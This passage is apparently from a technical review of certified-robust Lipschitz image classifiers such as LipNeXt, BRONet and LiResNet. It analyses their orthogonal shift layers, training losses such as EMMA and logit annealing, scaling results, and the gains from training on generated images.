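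2. Multiply the channel vector at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Split the channels into five groups. Move four of them by one position, each in a different direction (up, down, left or right), and leave the fifth in place. Values that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix M. The network can combine these into a single matrix.
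5. Add a bias and apply the activation.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, because the additions are the same for every image, the shift only rearranges numbers, and R and M are orthogonal. Without the shift, R and Rᵀ would cancel.

Steps 2 to 4 are mathematically an orthogonal convolution with a plus-shaped kernel, although the architecture runs without convolution operations and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson call it convolution-free. At each position, the output before M is the sum of one part of the vector there and one part of each of the four neighboring vectors. R determines the five perpendicular subspaces that these parts come from. BCOP's two-pixel kernels use the same construction with two subspaces. LipNeXt fixes the size of each subspace in advance and learns only its orientation. Brau and colleagues know of no method that updates a general convolution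 kernel directly while keeping the convolution 1-Lipschitz, and they describe the shift as a way around this unsolved problem.

Because of this structure, the parameter count overstates the network's degrees of freedom even more than it usually does for orthogonal layers. Rotating the channels within a group before the shift and undoing the rotation afterwards leaves the block's output unchanged, so many different matrices R give the same block. If the shift moves a quarter of the channels, a dimension count shows that each block has at most 0.71C² degrees of freedom, although it stores 2C² numbers. A billion-parameter LipNeXt therefore has fewer than 400 million degrees of freedom.

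### When a norm-preserving convolution must be a shift

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the shift with a theorem about single-channel convolutions on images that wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves every distance if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. It then only shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign.

As stated, the theorem is false, because it doesn't limit the size of the kernel relative to the image. The kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) on a cycle of three pixels is a counterexample. The squares of its entries add up to 1/9 + 4/9 + 4/9 = 1. Its inner product with itself shifted by one pixel is −2/9 + 4/9 − 2/9 = 0, and shifting by two pixels gives the same result. The matrix of this convolution therefore has perpendicular columns of length 1, so it is orthogonal, although the kernel has three non-zero entries.

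The error is in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps correctly show that the squares of the kernel's entries add up to 1 and that the entries add up to 1 or −1. For N non-zero entries, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives 1 ≤ N. The last step treats this as an equality without justification, which amounts to assuming that N = 1. The kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) meets both conditions with N = 3.

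For small kernels, the conclusion is correct and has a short proof. When the input image has one bright pixel, the output is a copy of the kernel (reversed or not, depending on convention). Images with different bright pixels are perpendicular as vectors, and a linear map that preserves lengths also preserves right angles, so copies of the kernel at different positions must be perpendicular. Suppose a one-dimensional kernel has at least two non-zero entries, the first being a and the last b. If one copy is shifted so that its a lines up with the other copy's b, and the copies don't also overlap by wrapping around the edge, their inner product is ab. This isn't zero, so the copies aren't perpendicular. The kernel must therefore have a single non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1 to preserve length.

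In two dimensions, the same argument works with the first and last non-zero entries in reading order. If the image has at least 2k − 1 pixels on each side, a shifted copy of a k-by-k kernel that overlaps the original can't also overlap it by wrapping around the image edge. For a 3-by-3 kernel, the minimum image size is 5 by 5, much smaller than the 16-by-16 grids common in certified classifiers.

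The corrected theorem rules out anything richer than a shift when each channel has its own kernel. Orthogonal convolutions that mix channels have many other forms, so the theorem doesn't show that shifts are the best choice for a network that may use such mixing.

### Activation and pooling

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of the first βC of the C channels and leaves the others unchanged, with β = 0.75 by default. The activation's slope is 1 or −1 in every channel, so it preserves the length of the gradient, as MinMax does.

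With β = 0.5, it is MinMax in rotated coordinates. For a pair (x₁, x₂), the orthogonal matrix with rows (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2 produces the difference and the sum, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and applying the transpose gives

½(x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|) = max(x₁, x₂) and ½(x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|) = min(x₁, x₂).

For example, the pair (1, 3) has difference −2 and sum 4. Taking the absolute value of the difference gives 2, and converting back gives (3, 1). The orthogonal matrices on either side of an activation can absorb the rotation between pairs and their sums and differences, so MinMax and β-Abs at β = 0.5 should be equally expressive. Changing β changes the share of channels the activation can fold.

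LipNeXt's final l2 pooling takes the Euclidean length of each channel's values. It is 1-Lipschitz because a change to a vector can't alter its length by more than the size of that change. Averaging would lose more signal. On a grid of 256 positions, the average can be scaled up to the sum divided by 16 and still be 1-Lipschitz, so a feature of size 1 at a single position would contribute only 1/16, compared with 1 under l2 pooling.

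### Width and depth on 400 ImageNet classes

To study scaling, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LipNeXt on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes and certified it at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. They first varied the width of a 32-block network and then varied the number of blocks at a width of 2,048. Arranging the results by parameter count puts networks of equal size side by side:

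| Parameters | Width, at 32 blocks | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Blocks, at width 2,048 | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

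Each doubling of the parameters by widening the network added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified robust accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Deepening the network helped about as much up to 32 blocks, but going from 32 to 64 added only 0.7 points, and going from 64 to 128 added nothing. The clean accuracy of the 8-block network may be a misprint, because it is only 8.3 points above the certified figure, while the gap for every other network in the table is between 17.6 and 21.7 points.

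If these depth results are right, compounding looseness isn't the cause, because the blocks, like the extra layers in LipConvNet, add no looseness to the bound. Optimisation is a more likely cause, since the blocks have no shortcuts and a wider network has fewer layers to coordinate.

However, a second experiment casts doubt on where depth stops helping. It kept the size at one billion parameters and traded depth against width:

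| Blocks | Width | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

A depth of 32 was best, but the certified accuracy in the last row is 2.1 points higher than in the last depth result of the previous table, although both describe the same network. *LipNeXt* doesn't explain the difference. With 50 validation images per class, the sampling error would be about 0.3 points, so the two runs probably used different training settings, or one of the figures is wrong. If 28.9% is correct, going from 64 to 128 blocks added 2.0 points and depth was still helping. The discrepancy is larger than the whole spread in the second table, so the advantage of 32 blocks is uncertain. The return from width is better supported because it rises steadily over five networks.

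### Full ImageNet

On all 1,000 classes, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, with training radii of up to 1.5 times the test radius. Except for one BRONet, the networks in this table trained on real images only:

| Network | Clean, trained for 36/255 (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Clean, trained for 1 (%) | Certified, 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
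| BRONet | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 3.6 points more than BRONet at 36/255 without generated images, and half a point more than BRONet with them. It has more than twenty times BRONet's 86 million parameters. At a radius of 1, it certified 8.2 points more than a LiResNet with fewer than 100 million parameters, the only earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. Nobody has shown what a LiResNet or BRONet of LipNeXt's size would achieve.

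Such a comparison would take a lot of compute, and LipNeXt's practical advantage is that it needs much less. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, the one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per epoch, while a BRONet less than a tenth of the size took 10.5. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which current hardware handles less efficiently. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16, a fast 16-bit number format, so it had to train in 32 bits. LipNeXt trained stably in bfloat16, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can invalidate a Lipschitz certificate.

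Going from one billion to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 points at a radius of 1, less than each doubling of width added on the 400-class subset. One doubling isn't enough to tell whether the returns are shrinking. The gains are consistent with smaller certified networks underfitting ImageNet, but a larger network can also generalise better without fitting the training data more closely. *LipNeXt* doesn't report training accuracy, which would show whether the larger network fit the data better.

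*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cites the 41.2% ImageNet result as a reference for deterministic certification, without reproducing it. In the paper's own tests at about the same radius, randomized smoothing reached 56.1% certified accuracy with a ResNet-50, which is much smaller than the two-billion-parameter deterministic network. However, smoothing needed 2,000 passes per image, and its certificates are probabilistic.

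### Where extra width went on CIFAR

Quadrupling LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters had mixed effects on the smaller datasets. Both networks have 32 blocks, and neither used generated data:

| Dataset | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
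| CIFAR-100 | 64 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network classified 350 more of the 10,000 test images correctly but certified 260 fewer at the largest radius. Among correct predictions, the share with a certified radius of at least 108/255 fell from 56% to 51%. The added capacity therefore produced more correct predictions with modest margins but fewer with large ones. The pattern was milder on CIFAR-100, where the gains shrank as the radius grew. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by about three to four percentage points at every radius.

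Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found that scaling up further on CIFAR kept raising clean accuracy but lowered certified robust accuracy. They attribute the drop to robust overfitting on small datasets. So at this size, a lack of parameters no longer seems to limit certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt's lead over the similarly sized BRONet grew from 0.6 points at 36/255 to 2.0 at 72/255 and 3.4 at 108/255, while clean accuracy was nearly the same. LipNeXt thus produced larger margins rather than more correct predictions. At the largest radius, an older AOL network did better than LipNeXt, certifying 49.0% despite a clean accuracy of only 71.6%. It had more parameters than the smaller LipNeXt but fewer than the larger one, so size alone doesn't determine the margins.

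### What the components contribute

To test the components, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson changed the 256-million-parameter network in one respect at a time:

| Change | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10, 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| No shift | 62.2 | 53.6 | 32.0 |
| Shift all channels instead of a quarter | 79.0 | 67.4 | 39.1 |
| No learned position numbers | 84.3 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
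| Zeros at the edges instead of wrapping | 84.6 | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| Both of the previous two changes | 84.5 | 72.4 | 43.5 |
| MinMax | 84.4 | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 43.8 |
| β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 43.2 |
| No singular value decomposition | 84.8 | 72.3 | 43.3 |
| No Lookahead | 84.4 | 72.4 | 43.5 |

The shift matters most. Without it, the blocks process each position separately and only the pooling step combines positions, but the network still classified 62.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

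Shifting all the channels cut certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 points. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson suggest that the network then loses information about where features came from. Another possible explanation is the geometry of the grid. If every channel moves by exactly one position in every block, each value alternates between black and white squares, as if on a chessboard. On a grid with even sides, such as LiResNet's 16-by-16, values that start on opposite colours can never reach the same square at the same time. Neighbouring positions have opposite colours, so the network can't combine their features until the final pooling. Leaving even a few channels in place would remove this obstacle. Training with a small unshifted group, or on a grid with odd sides, would test whether it explains the drop in accuracy.

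The edge treatment makes a smaller difference. Filling in zeros discards whatever moves off the grid, but it also marks where the edges are. Without the learned position numbers, filling in zeros did slightly better than wrapping (72.4% against 72.1%), but wrapping did better when the position numbers were included.

The choice of activation hardly matters. MinMax and β-Abs at β = 0.5, which should be equally expressive, differ by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and all four activations are within 0.7 points of each other. The sampling error of each figure is about 0.4 points. The result is slightly lower with β = 1, where every channel passes through an absolute value. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute this to the block no longer being able to pass its input through unchanged.

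Leaving out the singular value decomposition or Lookahead lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 or 0.9 points. Without the decomposition, the matrices' norms can drift from 1, so the certified accuracy reported for that variant is valid only if the certification used the actual norms.

None of these experiments replaces the manifold optimiser with a parameterisation of the same matrices, such as the Cholesky method or the matrix exponential, so it is unclear whether updating the matrices directly helps the network fit its training objective or only makes large networks practical to train. The 64-million-parameter version would be small enough to run this comparison, and certified accuracy on the training images would show any difference in fit.

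## How the training loss and the training data use capacity

A known Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee useful certificates. Brau and colleagues point out that training must also move the decision boundary away from the images. The loss determines how strongly each image affects the boundary, and the training set determines which images must share the limited slope. Changing either can make the same architecture appear to have more or less capacity.

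### A loss that a bounded network cannot bring to zero

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes and a margin m, the loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). An ordinary network can bring the loss close to zero by multiplying all its scores by a large number, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't.

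Take two images of different classes at a distance of 1. The difference between the two scores can change by at most √2 from one image to the other, so the two margins add up to at most √2. The average loss is lowest when they split this equally, with 0.707 each, and it is then

log(1 + e^(−0.707)) = 0.40.

Each image has a certified radius of 0.5, the largest that both can have at once, but the loss is still more than half of the 0.69 that equal scores would give.

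The lowest possible average loss is higher with more classes. For ten images, one from each class and all at a distance of 1 from each other, it is log(1 + 9e^(−0.707)) = 1.69, compared with 2.30 when all classes get equal scores.

Dividing the scores by a temperature T before the softmax changes these numbers without changing the network. At T = 0.1, the floor falls below 0.001 for the pair and to 0.008 for the ten images, although every certificate stays the same. A high training loss is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks capacity. (Béthune and colleagues define temperature as a multiplier, so the low settings at which their network underfitted correspond to a high T here.)

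The floor also depends on the distance between images. If the pair were 10 apart, each margin could reach 7.07, and the loss could fall below 0.001 even at T = 1. But Lai and colleagues trained three networks with different losses and found no training image with a margin above 2. At that margin, the loss at T = 1 is still at least 0.13.

### Temperature and offset

The temperature also changes which images the training works on. An image influences training in proportion to how fast the loss falls as its margin grows. At T = 1, the loss falls two thirds as fast for an image with a margin of 0.7 as for one on the decision boundary. At T = 0.1, it falls only 0.2% as fast. Training at a high temperature therefore keeps using slope on images that already have enough margin, while training at a low temperature uses it on images that are still misclassified or barely correct.

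If the temperature is too low, training stops before the margins are large enough to be useful. At T = 0.01, a margin of 0.05 already gives a loss of 0.007, but the certified radius is only a quarter of 36/255.

To prevent this, the loss subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score before the softmax. That score must then exceed the other classes' scores by about ξ before the image's gradient shrinks. The offset thus sets the target margin, and the temperature T sets how sharply the gradient shrinks around it. Lai and colleagues use T = 0.75 and ξ = 2, which they adapted from Prach and Lampert's loss for AOL networks. A margin of 2 corresponds to a certified radius of 1.41, more than three times the largest standard radius. Hardly any image reaches that margin, so the training loss stays high by design.

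With Lipschitz regularisation, training can adjust the effective temperature, because multiplying all the network's scores by ten has the same effect as dividing T by ten. For the CIFAR-10 network that Leino and colleagues trained with GloRo, the computed bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores was 15.8. The bound for a 1-Lipschitz network is √2, so their network behaved like a 1-Lipschitz one trained at a temperature of about 0.09. The loss floor is therefore mainly a problem for networks whose Lipschitz constant is fixed in advance.

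### GloRo's extra class and the EMMA loss

GloRo adds an artificial class that means "not certified". If class j has the highest score, the extra class gets the score

f⊥ = the largest value of fᵢ + ε·Kⱼᵢ over all rivals i,

where ε is the target radius and Kⱼᵢ bounds how fast the difference between scores j and i can change. This is the highest score that any rival could reach relative to class j within the radius. When the extra class wins, the network gives no certificate.

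Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network, for which K is √2, scores the correct class 2.1 and the runner-up 1.6. At a radius of 36/255, the extra class's score is 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, which is below the correct class's. At 108/255 it is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, which is above. Training with cross-entropy on all the scores, including this one, pushes it down, which either widens the margin or lowers K.

The extra class depends on only one competing class, and Hu and colleagues argue in *Unlocking* that this makes training inefficient when there are many classes. An update that increases the margin over one competing class can leave another as the closest competitor, and the next update may make the first one closest again. During the first 100 epochs, the closest competitor changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of Tiny-ImageNet images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

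Their alternative, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), raises the scores of all rivals at once:

loss = −log( exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + ε̃ᵢ·K_yᵢ) ),

where y is the correct class. The radius ε̃ᵢ depends on how the image is doing against rival i:

- If the rival is ahead of the correct class, ε̃ᵢ is zero, and the loss treats that rival as ordinary cross-entropy would.
- If the correct class is ahead but not by enough for a certificate at ε, ε̃ᵢ is the radius already certified against that rival. This raises the rival to an exact tie.
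- If the image already has a certificate at ε against that rival, ε̃ᵢ equals ε.

For scores of 2.1, 1.6 and 1.2 and a radius of 108/255, EMMA raises the rivals to 2.1 and 1.8, and both then contribute to the gradient. Training treats ε̃ᵢ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise a tied rival's raised score would equal f_y, and that rival would have no influence.

The loss is therefore a poor measure of progress. With two classes, it stays at log 2, or 0.69, for every image that the network classifies correctly but can't yet certify, no matter how close the image is to being certified.

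Hu and colleagues also tried the fixed-margin loss, which uses the full ε for every image from the start. This is the loss that needed weaker augmentation or a smaller training radius to avoid underfitting. With K = 15.8 and ε = 36/255, an image exactly on the boundary pulls with a strength of 0.90 under the fixed margin and 0.50 under EMMA. EMMA also puts no pressure on the Lipschitz constant while the image is misclassified. Networks trained with the fixed margin had a larger gap between clean and certified accuracy and performed worse overall.

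To measure the effect of EMMA, Hu and colleagues compared it with GloRo's version of TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy against robustness. Both networks had 12 blocks and 256 channels, and the certified figures are for 36/255:

| Network | Dataset | TRADES, clean (%) | EMMA, clean (%) | TRADES, certified (%) | EMMA, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
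| Plain convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Plain convolutional | Tiny-ImageNet | 42.2 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| LiResNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 45.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

For LiResNet, the gain in certified accuracy from EMMA grows with the number of classes, as expected from the argument about changing rivals. But EMMA also lowered clean accuracy by two to four points on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, LiResNet certified 70% of its correct predictions with EMMA and 65% with TRADES. EMMA seems to have moved capacity from classifying images correctly to enlarging margins, rather than adding capacity.

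### The capacity argument for logit annealing

Certificate regularisation, an earlier addition to cross-entropy, subtracts γ times the margin from the loss whenever the margin is positive. Every correctly classified image therefore contributes a gradient of at least γ towards a larger margin, however large its margin already is. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity for this. Their argument has three steps and starts from the ramp loss, which is 1 for an image with a margin of zero or less, 0 for a margin of at least τ, and falls linearly in between.

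1. A standard generalisation bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected ramp loss on new images is at most the training ramp loss plus 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Here n is the number of training images, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in question can match random labels.
2. The ramp loss on new images is never smaller than the error rate P on new images. Rearranging gives

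   training ramp loss ≥ P − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

3. For an L-Lipschitz network, R is at most L/τ times the average length of the training images. A small L therefore makes R small and raises the lower bound on the training loss.

Lai and colleagues conclude that training can't enlarge every margin indefinitely and should stop spending capacity on images whose margins are already large.

The inequality limits the gap between training and test performance, so a network with low complexity can't fit its training images much better than new ones. It doesn't imply that the network must fit the training images badly, because it allows a low training loss when the error on new images is also low.

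The bound is also vacuous at realistic values. A CIFAR-10 image with every pixel at one half has a length of 27.7. With L = 1 and τ = 2, the limit on R for such images is 13.9. This puts the right-hand side below −26, and the ramp loss is never negative. The two-image example supports the same conclusion more soundly, because neighbouring images of different classes share a fixed total margin, so enlarging one margin beyond what it needs can reduce another.

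### How annealing redistributes the pull

The logit annealing loss is

−T·(1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the correct class's probability after applying the offset and temperature. The factor (1 − p)^β, which Lai and colleagues adapted from a method called focal loss, shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. They set β to 5.

The formulas give the pull of an image in the two-class case. The table uses γ = 0.5 for certificate regularisation, and T = 0.75 and ξ = 2 for the last two columns:

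| Margin | Certified radius | Cross-entropy | With certificate regularisation | Offset and temperature only | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 36/255 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 0.6 | 108/255 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 1.41 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

With certificate regularisation, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin jumps where the margin is zero. Its size is about 0.5 for an image that the network gets slightly wrong and twice that for one it gets slightly right. Lai and colleagues criticise this jump, and they also claim that the regulariser's gradient grows without limit as p approaches 1. That is true only of the gradient with respect to p. The regulariser's gradient with respect to the margin, which is what the network can change, is constant.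 It still comes to dominate because the gradient from cross-entropy fades.

Logit annealing mostly stops the loss from enlarging margins that are already well above 1, but few images have such margins. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius with annealing was 0.284, which corresponds to a margin of 0.40. Around that margin, annealing has nearly the same effect on every image.

The experiments with β agree with this calculation. In a ten-layer LipConvNet on CIFAR-100, raising β from 1 to 7 left certified robust accuracy at 36/255 between 35.5% and 35.7%. At 108/255, accuracy fell steadily from 17.2% to about 16%, as expected if annealing makes training focus less on large margins. Lai and colleagues didn't report a run with β = 0, which would leave only the offset and temperature. Much of the benefit of their loss may come from those two settings.

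### Which radii gain and which lose

The next table gives the change in percentage points when Lai and colleagues switched to logit annealing. The LipConvNet had used plain cross-entropy, and BRONet had used the loss from the LiResNet recipe. None of these networks trained on generated images.

| Network | Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvNet | CIFAR-10 | −0.6 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +3.4 |
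| LipConvNet | CIFAR-100 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| LipConvNet | Tiny-ImageNet | +1.4 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BRONet, 37 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| BRONet, 75 million parameters | Tiny-ImageNet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
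| BRONet, 86 million parameters | ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

The new loss improved on plain cross-entropy at every certified radius. Part of that gain must come from training for a margin at all, since cross-entropy at T = 1 has no offset. Cross-entropy with certificate regularisation is a closer competitor, and the new loss improved the LipConvNets over it by at most 1.1 points at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-100.

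BRONet was already trained with a loss designed to increase margins, and the effect of annealing there depended on the dataset. On datasets with many classes, certified accuracy rose by up to two points, mostly with larger gains at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, it rose slightly at the smallest radius and fell by up to two points at the largest. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their results at 108/255 are less consistent, and that they chose the settings using a LipConvNet on CIFAR-100. When they trained a LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with generated images, annealing raised certified accuracy at the largest radius by 1.1 points instead of lowering it.

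A plot of the margins of individual training images, which few papers in this field include, shows that logit annealing put more images between 0.4 and 0.8 than cross-entropy did. The loss therefore changed how the network fit the training data, not only how well it generalised.

### Adding generated images

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images that resemble its training set, and can then produce any number of new labelled images. In *Unlocking*, Hu and colleagues generated a million images for each small dataset and filled half of every batch with them. The large LiResNet's certified robust accuracy at 36/255 rose by 3.2 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets, clean accuracy rose by less than a point, so most of the gain came from larger margins on images the network already classified correctly.

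Hu and colleagues improved this pipeline in *A Recipe*, using their LiResNet with CHORD layers. They replaced the original generator (IDDPM) with a better one (EDM), filtered out the 20% of generated images whose labels a separate classifier found least convincing, and varied the mix in each batch:

| Generator | Filtered | Real to generated | CIFAR-10, 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
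| None | – | 1:0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | No | 1:1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | Yes | 1:1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | No | 1:1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | Yes | 1:1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | Yes | 1:2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | Yes | 1:3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | Yes | 0:1 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Adding generated images to the training data helped most. On CIFAR-10, the first mix that included them added 6.4 points, and all later improvements to the pipeline together added 2.5. Filtering helped more on CIFAR-100, by 1.1 to 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues explain that with more classes, the generator more often produces an image that doesn't match its label.

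Some of the gain may come from longer training. A 1:3 batch contains 256 real and 768 generated images. If an epoch means one pass through the real images, this network processes four times as many images as one trained on real images alone. The comparison doesn't include a real-only run with four times the computation.

The filter also brings in outside information, because its classifier started from a network trained on 940 million other images, while the generators learned only from the original training sets. The 78.1% therefore doesn't come from CIFAR-10 data alone, but judging from the IDDPM and EDM comparisons, the filter accounts for less than half a percentage point of it.

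Lai and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without generated images and reported all three radii. The gain from generated images, in percentage points, was as follows:

| Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +6.0 | +8.3 | +9.8 | +10.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | +8.0 | +8.2 | +8.6 | +7.3 |
| ImageNet | +3.6 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +2.0 |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at every radius rose more than clean accuracy did. These gains are several times larger than those from any change of loss in the BRONet experiments.

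### Are generated images helpful because they are easy?

Hu and colleagues propose that generated images help because "generated data are easier to classify on average", not because they are better than real images. They point out that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. In their account, a Lipschitz network underfits and uses much of its capacity on hard examples, such as outliers and images very near the decision boundary. Fitting these does little for robustness elsewhere. Adding easy images lowers the share of hard ones in each batch, so the network can use its capacity for a smoother boundary.

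They contrast this with ordinary training, where a network can fit hard examples without much trouble and learns from them. They cite a study in which adding six generated images for every real one lowered standard accuracy on ImageNet.

This account makes some sense, because fitting two nearly identical images with different labels requires a steep change in the scores, and the two can never both have a useful certificate. *Unlocking* notes that ImageNet contains many mislabelled images and many photographs that show several objects. A loss that keeps pushing the network to fit such cases uses some of the slope that the constraint allows without producing certificates.

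But the results with generated images alone fit this explanation less well. The network trained on them had the easiest training set, yet its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.7 points lower than with the best mix. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but a network that can't overfit 50,000 real images is unlikely to overfit a much larger number of generated ones. More likely, the generated images differ from real ones in some respects, so the network learned a slightly different task. Measuring its certified accuracy on new generated images would distinguish these explanations, since it should be high if the two kinds of image differ and low if the network has overfitted.

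The number of different images is an alternative explanation. Lai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with four million generated images, at a 1:3 ratio of real to generated images. The network saw each real image about 800 times but each generated one only about 30 times, so memorising images helped much less.

Several experiments could test whether generated images help because they are easy to classify or because there are many of them. One could keep the 1:3 ratio and the training time but use only 50,000 different generated images. If the gain comes from ease, most of it should remain. In that case, it should also mostly disappear when the generated images are selected to be as hard for an ordinary classifier as the real ones. A third experiment, which needs no generator, is to remove the hardest few per cent of the real training images. This should raise certified accuracy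 on test images if those examples really take up capacity that could be used to fit the others.

### How an underfitted network can gain from more data

If a network did equally badly on training and test images, more images of the same kind would hardly help, because the training set would already represent new images well enough. A gain of eight points therefore means that the network did better on its training images than on test images, or that the generated images made the task easier, and the network could still be underfitting in both cases.

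Suppose a network certifies 85% of its training images and 70% of its test images. The 15% of training images it fails to certify are evidence of underfitting, and the 15-point gap between the two rates is a failure to generalise. More data might change the rates to 82% and 78%, so that the network fits its training images less well but certifies more test images. A network can therefore underfit and still need more data. These figures are invented because the papers don't report the real ones.

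Prach and Lampert, who blame a shortage of data, found that doubling the training data added about five points. LiResNet's extra dense layers helped much more with generated images than without them, which also favours a shortage of data as the explanation. A larger network can memorise more of the real images, so it should gain more from additional ones. If the generated images helped mainly by sparing the network hard examples, the larger network should have needed that help less. The networks with and without the extra layers had different training radii, which may account for some of the difference.

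The ImageNet results suggest the same thing. The LiResNet certifies a much smaller share of ImageNet than of CIFAR-10, so easier images would presumably help it most on ImageNet, but it gained the least there. ImageNet already has over a million real images. The comparison isn't exact, because Lai and colleagues used a 1:1 mix on ImageNet and a 1:3 mix on the CIFAR datasets.

Weight decay, which often reduces overfitting, provides a smaller clue. Lai and colleagues kept it for the CIFAR networks trained on real images but dropped it when they added generated images, because it no longer helped.

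Comparing certified accuracy on the real training images with and without generated data would largely show how generated data helps. If generated images mainly prevent overfitting, adding them should lower this accuracy while raising test accuracy. If they mainly free capacity, the network should certify more of the easy training images and fewer of the hard ones.

### Robust overfitting in larger networks

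When LipNeXt was trained only on real images, making it larger eventually lowered its certified robust accuracy on the CIFAR datasets. The *LipNeXt* paper attributes this to robust overfitting but gives no separate figures for these networks.

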